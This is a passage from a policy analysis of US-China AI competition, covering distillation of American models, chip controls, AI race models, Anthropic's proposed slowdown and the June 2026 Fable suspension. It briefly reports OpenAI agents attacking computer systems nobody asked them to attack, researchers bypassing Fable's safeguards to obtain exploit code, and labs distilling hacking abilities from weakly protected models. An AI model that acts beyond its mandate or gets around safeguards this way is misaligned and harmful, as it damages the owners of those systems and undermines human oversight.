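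Chinese laboratories also learn from American ones without using their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread as researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct inventions from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories soon built their own.

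ChinaTalk calls following American work "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy training data and exercises at a fraction of the original price. It can also learn about new methods from former employees of American firms or, in the worst case, steal the weights. ChinaTalk therefore thinks drafting saves somewhat more time than IFP's figure of 6.5 months. Barring Chinese laboratories as customers affects only the part of this gain that comes from using American models.

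That part also includes the kind of engineering help that Clark's speed-up test measured. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to research model design, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. IFP's figure covers distillation, so it presumably leaves out this help, which should become more valuable as models get better at AI research. A rule against distillation would not prevent this use, but a rule against selling to AI developers would if they could not evade it.

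### Does distillation hide the effect of chip controls?

Anthropic answers critics of chip controls by arguing that Chinese progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models" and therefore does not show that the controls have failed. This argument holds only if Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, the controls are an important cause of the shortage, and distillation makes up for a good part of it.

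Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. American laboratories can use about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, a smaller gap because Chinese companies get many American chips despite export controls. This year they have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits, and they rent better chips abroad. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply roughly two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

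Chinese chips cannot yet replace Nvidia's. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's newer network has less than half the capacity of Nvidia's, though Huawei is catching up. China also cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory.

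The controls are a large part of the reason, but Chinese companies also have less money. In testimony to Congress, Chan attributed the shortage to both export controls and limited capital. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so some of the 16-fold gap would probably remain even if Washington lifted every control. This is especially so while Beijing discourages purchases of American chips.

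Anthropic's claim that distillation masks the effect of chip controls is therefore plausible, and IFP's estimate supports it. Anthropic's further claim that distillation at scale requires advanced chips is weaker. A laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects, but Anthropic's servers generate those answers. Distillation is attractive because it spares a Chinese laboratory some of the computing, so it is partly a way around chip controls.

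American developers strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which should have tested whether distillation had been hiding the effect of the controls. If it had, the gap between American and Chinese models should now widen, and there are signs that it is widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that a lag of three to six months might grow to nine, and that DeepSeek was struggling with the new defences. On one index of general ability, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47.

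The US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to chips. The index had also changed its tests in ways that slightly lowered Chinese scores. If the gap does reach nine months, both sets of measures could be partly responsible, but nobody could say how much each contributed.

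### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when a laboratory distils it. This is true almost by definition for filters and monitoring, since a distiller collects only Claude's answers. Refusals could transfer, because a model trained on them along with Claude's other answers would learn to refuse some of the same requests. But a laboratory that wants useful answers has good reason to discard the refusals.

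A distilled model need not be unsafe, because its developer can still train it to refuse dangerous requests and filter any version it hosts. DeepSeek evidently cares about some kinds of refusal, because it used Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Whether a Chinese model helps with a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developer adds after copying, by choice or because the law requires them.

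CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. That is consistent with Anthropic's warning but does not show that distillation caused the problem, because Moonshot might have released an equally permissive model trained without Claude. To find out, someone would have to train two similar models, one with Claude's answers and one without, give both the same safety training, and compare what they refuse.

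The stronger version of Anthropic's concern is that distillation may give a laboratory a more dangerous model sooner than it could have built one. If that laboratory neglects safeguards, the world gets an unprotected model earlier. Filters on the original model can help. Zhipu's researchers tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protections. This suggests that a developer's filters can keep its own model's most dangerous skills from being copied, but a determined laboratory will look for whichever American model is least protected.

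### Would losing access make Chinese laboratories stronger?

Some people in China think distillation is bad for Chinese AI. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that the aim was to avoid trouble with the White House. But according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason: Zhang thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to "truly surpass" the original. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to originate.

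If they are right, American defences might help Chinese laboratories by forcing them to develop their own methods. The laboratories have the talent to do it. DeepSeek's work on efficient models is original and influential, and more than half of the world's leading AI researchers come from China. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled Claude because they were short of chips and good data and wanted to move fast, which suggests they chose imitation for convenience.

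But the same shortages would make independence harder for Chinese laboratories. As ChinaTalk argues, laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with fewer to discover better methods faster. American laboratories can also adopt Chinese efficiency methods once they are published. Losing access to American models therefore almost certainly slows Chinese developers in the short run. It is much harder to predict whether it makes them stronger after several years, and the defences have not been in place long enough to tell.

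ByteDance may eventually provide evidence of how much this access matters. If its models keep pace with those of Chinese rivals that continue to distil, after allowing for ByteDance's greater wealth and computing power, access to American models probably matters less than IFP estimates. If ByteDance falls behind and Zhang reverses the ban, that would be good evidence that Claude's answers were useful.

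## Whether a longer lead is used for caution or agreement

A lead makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time to reduce risks. A developer that is six months ahead could use the time for testing, or it could release its model at once and start on the next one, in which case the lead would earn it money without making anyone much safer. Access restrictions might lengthen the lead, but American developers and their government decide how to use it.

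### How much caution a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

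Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second-best team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome that it values at 0.5, so losing is also worth 0.3 to it. It therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by doing so.

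The example still leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution and the risk would disappear, which is Amodei's argument in mathematical form. But enmity matters as much as the lead. If a restriction raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.72, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Critics who say restrictions provoke Beijing are in effect predicting something like this. Nobody has measured either quantity for the real race, so the model can't show who is right.

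How cautious the leading developer can be depends on its lead over the second-best team, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Slowing Chinese laboratories therefore gives Anthropic no extra time against OpenAI. It helps only if a law or an agreement slows the American developers together, so that they can share their lead over China.

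### Later models and an experiment

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. No team can respond to seeing a rival slow down, or copy the leader's work. Later researchers have changed these assumptions, and their results are mixed on whether a lead produces caution.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other over time. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if, and only if, the other stops too. Both may then race until disaster strikes if each is slow enough to detect that the other has stopped, and they always do if they have little trust in each other to behave rationally.

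Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers consider different kinds of information. Fudenberg and Koh consider knowledge of whether a rival has stopped, which negotiators would need to verify. Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of how strong a rival is, which tempts evenly matched teams to cut corners. In one version of their model, with two teams and the highest enmity, the chance of disaster is one half if nobody knows anyone's capability and two thirds if everybody does.

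In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), firms can pause and restart. If the danger is serious enough, the leader may race a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing meanwhile. If the danger is low, neither firm holds back. So a leader uses its lead for caution only when it takes the risk seriously, and it may lose the lead by doing so.

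In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find something similar for two states that can either race or pause. States that are nearly level tend to race because each fears the other will win. A state that is well ahead and afraid of losing control of AI may pause, but the state behind may then race because it sees a chance to overtake.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* is harder for supporters of restriction to answer. In its model, a very hostile laggard close behind the leader gambles for advantage by using a dangerous technology before it is safe. In that case, the risk to everyone falls if the laggard catches up. If the rivals are less hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using the technology. A long lead could therefore be safer than a short one, and a short lead over a bitter rival might be worse than none. The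 model doesn't measure leads in months, so it is hard to say which case resembles the present one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides a little experimental evidence. In the study, 338 people played a racing game in pairs. Each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move paid more but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. When both players had just moved safely, the one ahead tended to take fewer risks in the next round.

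That fits the argument for a lead, but the result is fragile. The researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another. Being ahead did not seem to make players more careful if they had just taken a risk. Whether the opponent had just taken a risk predicted players' caution much better than being ahead did. In the game, a risk could also harm only the player who took it, whereas a badly controlled AI could harm everyone.

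### What developers have done with their lead

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

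Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how a dangerous one might behave. He changed his mind because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

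But by Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so they could not gain a year or two just by letting China catch up. He nevertheless said coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That would require Chinese developers to slow down too, whether by agreement or because they lacked chips or had less to copy. Amodei asked for both an agreement and tighter controls. When asked about the plan on CBS, he called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma", according to Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

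At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would continue past January if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If these accounts are right, the company is using the time roughly as supporters of a lead intend.

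However, the six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can keep finding better ways to build models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

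Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. If developers kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait. On the same forecasting model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are medians from wide ranges and depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development.

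Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

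Tech Trenches also mentions a case that may have involved a larger sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The estimate is his own, but four months is a long time to keep a finished model from customers. Anthropic presumably lost most of that ground to American competitors, which restrictions on China do not slow.

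OpenAI has mostly expressed support. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's concerns in September and told Fortune that company officials had discussed pausing tests, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On the day of Anthropic's November announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

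These cases show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay, but not that it would accept a longer one if China were further behind. Anthropic chose six weeks when it thought the American lead was at most a year. Whether it would take six months with a two-year lead is unknown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, gives some reason to think that competition keeps developers from slowing down. The signers endorsed the statement that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research, but did not ask for a longer national lead.

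People who want more caution disagree about whether the present lead is long enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, although he considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the American lead would be much too short even if restrictions doubled it.

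### A president who wants to keep the lead

The government could make American developers slow down together, but President Trump has rejected the idea. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate.

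Amodei thinks Americans can spend part of the lead on safety. Trump sees the lead as a reason to keep going, and if winning is all that matters, no lead is long enough to give any of it up for safety. In that case, restrictions that lengthen the lead would not improve safety this way while he is in office. A later president might use the extra months differently, if any were left by then.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He suspected they were partly worried about being sued over a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that no law stops one company from slowing down, but a company that did so alone would lose ground to its American competitors.

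The administration has not rejected every form of caution. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says a White House accord has since recommended measures like his outside evaluators for the whole industry. Such checks might catch a dangerous model without delaying developers much, so a government that wants to win could accept them more easily than a slowdown.

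### What a slowdown would cost

Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. A more optimistic analysis, published by ChinaTalk in December 2026, argues that Chinese laboratories would also slow down, because so much of their progress comes from following American work.

One approach would limit the resources American developers can use for research, for example by capping their computing power. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. A developer that gives up a large share of its chips therefore loses less of its lead than one might expect.

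The Institute for Progress figures that ChinaTalk uses give a rough idea of the cost. On those figures, each halving of American computing power would take 3.25 months off the lead. The result depends on whether distillation always saves Chinese laboratories 6.5 months or always recovers half of whatever lead exists:

| Computing power given up | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation saves 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
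|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

On these figures, the United States could halve its computing power for AI and stay ahead. A deeper cut might use up the whole lead. The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories get no more chips in the meantime, which becomes less likely the longer a slowdown lasts.

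The other policy would let developers keep building but make them test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratories would grow as fast as before. If American developers released each model six months later, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between the two countries would probably hold and might widen.

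The gap couldn't widen indefinitely. If distillation saves a Chinese laboratory only about six months, holding models back for longer than that wouldn't slow it any further. If Chinese laboratories didn't slow down at all, the best model on sale in China might be only a couple of weeks behind the best one on sale in America. American developers would still be well ahead in private, but their customers would see little difference between the models on sale in the two countries.

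A release delay gives testers time to check whether the public could misuse a model. It does much less to reduce the danger that worried Amodei in September, because developers would still be running their most capable models internally. The delay could also make an agreement harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' newest capabilities stay hidden, because each firm can build a larger lead before the other can respond.

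Both of ChinaTalk's policies would use up less of the American lead if Chinese laboratories kept learning from American models, which supporters of access restrictions want to prevent. If the restrictions succeeded, the lead might grow from 6.5 months to 13, but Chinese laboratories would then have no reason to slow down when American ones held a model back. The six or so months that distillation is worth can either lengthen the lead or reduce the loss from a slowdown, so an argument for both restrictions and a slowdown should not count them twice.

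A lead could also protect the United States if an agreement broke down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long two rivals can sustain an agreement to hold back, finds that a lead gives the leading country time to respond, because a rival that breaks the agreement must first catch up. A rival that relies little on copying catches up sooner. If restrictions eventually pushed Chinese laboratories to develop strong methods of their own, an American lead would offer less protection than its length suggests.

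### Whether a lead brings Beijing to an agreement

Anthropic has argued that a longer lead would give democracies more influence in safety negotiations with China. A country that expects to lose a race has some reason to want everyone to slow down, and a country ahead can offer to slow down without fearing it will immediately fall behind.

A longer lead could also make agreement harder. A mutual slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which suits the leader most, and a leader with a very large advantage may see no need to offer much in return. Lifland thinks the United States should instead pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiation failed, he thinks it should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

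Part of the Chinese response to Amodei's September plan was to call it a trick. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the criticism to China's commerce ministry, but Reuters traces the phrase "Cold War playbook" to a Global Times editorial. The editorial said that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

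An editorial in a state-backed newspaper is not a government's negotiating position. But Amodei had made this reading easy by calling for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. He did so again in November, when he described his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the slowdown was meant to apply equally to both countries.

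The two governments have still kept talking. They agreed at their May summit to hold talks on AI, and Reuters reported that they planned to discuss the risks of frontier models in mid-September, shortly before Trump received Xi at the White House. Amodei later praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The timing of the talks is poor evidence that pressure works, though supporters of restriction might read the talks that way. The main chip controls were more than three years old by the May summit, and for long periods under them the two countries had agreed on very little about AI. The American lead was also not especially long in May, when Anthropic itself put it at "at least several months", so the talks don't fit well with the idea that a long lead makes Beijing willing to negotiate.

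Fear of accidents is at least as good an explanation. Models had become more capable, and by September OpenAI's agents had shown how one company's mistake could spread to systems elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that states become more willing to pause as they expect more harm from a loss of control, even if the gap between them stays the same. The presidents were also due to meet anyway, and AI was only one of several subjects.

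The talks don't show that restrictions are harmless either, because Beijing might have agreed to more without them. A hotline also doesn't require either country to slow down, admit inspectors or give up any of its position in the race, so both could want one whatever the size of the American lead. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models would be a much harder test, since each country would have to find out quickly whether the other had stopped.

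## Whether restrictions move users to other providers

A Chinese-owned company that loses access to Claude may switch to OpenAI, a Chinese laboratory or an open-weight model on its own servers. Critics of restriction expect many users to switch, but this is hard to test because companies often change AI providers for reasons unrelated to access rules. The June 2026 directive is the closest thing to an experiment because it cut off every customer's access to two models on a date that no customer chose.

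### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but only Fable was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find security flaws in software.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). After the episode ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

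Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, keeping foreigners away from Fable did little to deny them this ability, because they could get it from a Chinese model. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the government has never published the directive or stated its legal basis. The public account of the government's reasons therefore comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which opposed the directive. A US official did confirm that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

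Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who believed that no government had previously enforced export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls applied to shipments of chips or transfers of weights, which a customs officer or a lawyer can check in advance. The directive depended on each user's nationality. A billing address might show where a customer lives but not her nationality, so Anthropic suspended both models for Americans too, while leaving its other models running.

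On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old filter. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

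Customers who wanted to replace Fable could not simply switch to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners.

### What users did without Fable

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. All of them had used Fable during the three days before the suspension. Anthropic's coding agent can add a line to each submission it helps with, naming the model used. While Fable was available, 82.3% of the group's Claude-labelled submissions named it. During the suspension, fewer than 1% of the submissions that still carried a Claude label named Fable, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model.

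These percentages cannot show how many people left Anthropic, because a developer who switched to a Chinese model would no longer produce any labelled work. Hua's figures for the share of all the group's submissions with a Claude label are a partial check. That share was 6.7% before Fable came out, rose to 16.5% in the three Fable days, and fell back to 6.7% during the suspension. The directive seems to have ended a burst of interest in a new model without driving away many of Anthropic's regular users.

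The developers also submitted about five pieces of code a day before, during and after the suspension. Access to Fable raised the share of submissions accepted into a project within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the developers accepted their own work, so acceptance is a weak measure of quality. Still, developers who can finish the same jobs with Opus 4.8 have little reason to look for another provider.

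Spending data from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, show a similar pattern among American businesses. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June, to 42.4%. It also reports the share of AI-spending businesses that use model-serving platforms, which offer many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. That share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July, growing at about the same pace after the directive as before. Of the businesses on these platforms in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so they were adding models to the ones they had.

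*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the directive, and then recovered. Ramp's data covers American businesses, which had the least to fear from a rule about foreigners, so it may miss the customers most likely to leave.

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers in many countries send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on a personal website, measured its traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the first week of June, 20.7% in the week of Fable's release and 17.6% in the last week of June. Z.ai's share reportedly rose from zero to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost.

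The zero is a mistake. The site's own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the traffic the site counted. Z.ai still grew quickly, but the timing does not fit the idea that the directive sent people there. GLM's traffic stayed below its usual level for three days after the directive, including Monday 15 June, and jumped on the Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 first appeared in the figures. Some of those users may have been looking for a replacement for Fable, but a cheap new model would have attracted many of them anyway.

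The combined share of the five Chinese companies in the tally barely changed, from about 67% of traffic in the first week of June to 66% in the last. Much of GLM's growth therefore probably came from other Chinese models. DeepSeek's share fell from 28.9% to 22.1%. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% in the week of the directive to 4.5%.

This tally is rough. It counted about 29 trillion tokens in the week to 15 June, while Digital Today reported OpenRouter's own total as 47.1 trillion. The listed companies' shares also add up to nearly 100% of traffic in the first week but only 95% in the last. Adjusting for that would turn the Chinese companies' small loss into a gain of about two percentage points, which is still modest for a month in which the most capable American model became unavailable.

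Investors seem to have expected the directive to move users to Z.ai. The company's shares rose by over 30% in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the directive, Gordon reported. But Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.2, and its shares had already risen more than 800% since January, so the directive may explain only part of the jump.

### How much of the market Chinese models have

Articles about displacement often cite a rise in Chinese models' share of OpenRouter from under 2% to about 61%. The 2% figure comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, and measures their share of all traffic on the platform in one week of late 2024. Aigazine published the 61% figure in early 2026. It covers only the ten most-used models, which handled about 8.7 trillion tokens, 5.3 trillion of them through Chinese models. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the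 rise because the second leaves out hundreds of less popular models.

Other counts calculate shares from different totals. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives a share of all traffic, which is the right comparison for the 2024 figure. *The ATOM Report* (2026) covers only open-weight models, both on OpenRouter and on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026) has the most recent numbers but lists the country of only the nine most-used models.

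| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All OpenRouter traffic | Late 2024 | As low as 1.2% | *State of AI* |
| All OpenRouter traffic | Some weeks of 2025 | Nearly 30% | *State of AI* |
| OpenRouter traffic to open-weight models | January 2026 | 72.7% | *The ATOM Report* |
| Ten most-used models on OpenRouter | Early 2026 | 61% | Aigazine |
| All OpenRouter traffic | Weeks from 8 February 2026 | 30% to 46% | The Decoder |
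| All OpenRouter traffic | 23–29 November 2026 | At least 66% | etnet |
| New adaptations of open-weight models on Hugging Face | February 2026 | 70% | *The ATOM Report* |

The growth appears on all of these measures. By November, Chinese models among the top nine handled about 166 trillion of OpenRouter's 252 trillion weekly tokens, or 66%, while American models in the top nine handled 14 trillion. The headline claim that Chinese models get 12 times as much use leaves out the remaining 72 trillion tokens, which went to models outside the top nine. The Chinese share is also volatile. It was about 53% the week before, based on totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A single DeepSeek model handled 100 trillion tokens in the later week, so a few large customers running automated jobs could change the total substantially.

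Tokens are also a poor measure of how many people use a model or how much they value it. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Anthropic accounted for about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending. OpenRouter's data also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, buy through Amazon or Google, or run a downloaded model on their own machines, and they mostly exclude large companies with their own contracts.

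Hugging Face covers downloaded models but doesn't measure how often people use them. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen, many of which may have few users or none. Research papers are a better sign of actual use, at least among scientists. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models research papers used. Of the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight family, and 60.5% of those, or about 27% of the total, used a Chinese one.

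### Price, quality and customisation

Most of this growth came before the June directive. Chinese open-weight models went from almost nothing to nearly 30% of OpenRouter traffic in some weeks of 2025. By the time the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, their share had exceeded 30% every week for four months. OpenAI's 2024 block and Anthropic's ownership rule did not apply to most developers outside China, so something else must have attracted them.

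Price is the most obvious possible reason for users to switch providers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June, while Fable cost $50. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open-weight models were 60% to 90% cheaper than American ones, The Decoder reported. Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. The saving on a whole task can be smaller than the price per token suggests, because cheaper models can use more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a comparison in which GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

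When the government stopped restricting Fable, businesses could again buy the most capable model on the market, but they mostly used cheaper ones. In the following month, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which attributes this to cost.

Quality matters too, although a model doesn't have to be the best to attract users. DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as American models released a few months earlier, which is good enough for most corporate work, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out. A company can use a cheap model to summarise documents and keep an expensive one for its hardest problems. Good releases also bring in users quickly. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within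 two months of DeepSeek releasing R1.

Open-weight models also let a company train the model on its own material and keep its data away from a supplier that might compete with it. Fortune (2026) lists this control among the reasons American businesses choose them. This rival explanation overlaps with the critics' argument, because a customer who wants control may partly want protection against losing access. Market shares cannot separate that motive from the others.

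### Chip controls and open projects

Restrictions could also have helped Chinese models indirectly, by giving developers a reason to build on software that no foreign government can withdraw. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on GitHub in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They chose four dates: the August 2022 signing of the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American chip manufacturing, and the announcements of chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

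For the weeks around each date, they counted how many times developers "forked" each project, or copied it into their own accounts to use or change. They compared every week with the week just before the event, and activity they attributed to China with activity they attributed to the United States. They made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models, which helps to remove general changes in GitHub use.

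Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. That is about one extra Chinese fork per project every seven weeks and one extra American fork every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around the chip controls, as one would expect if the controls caused it.

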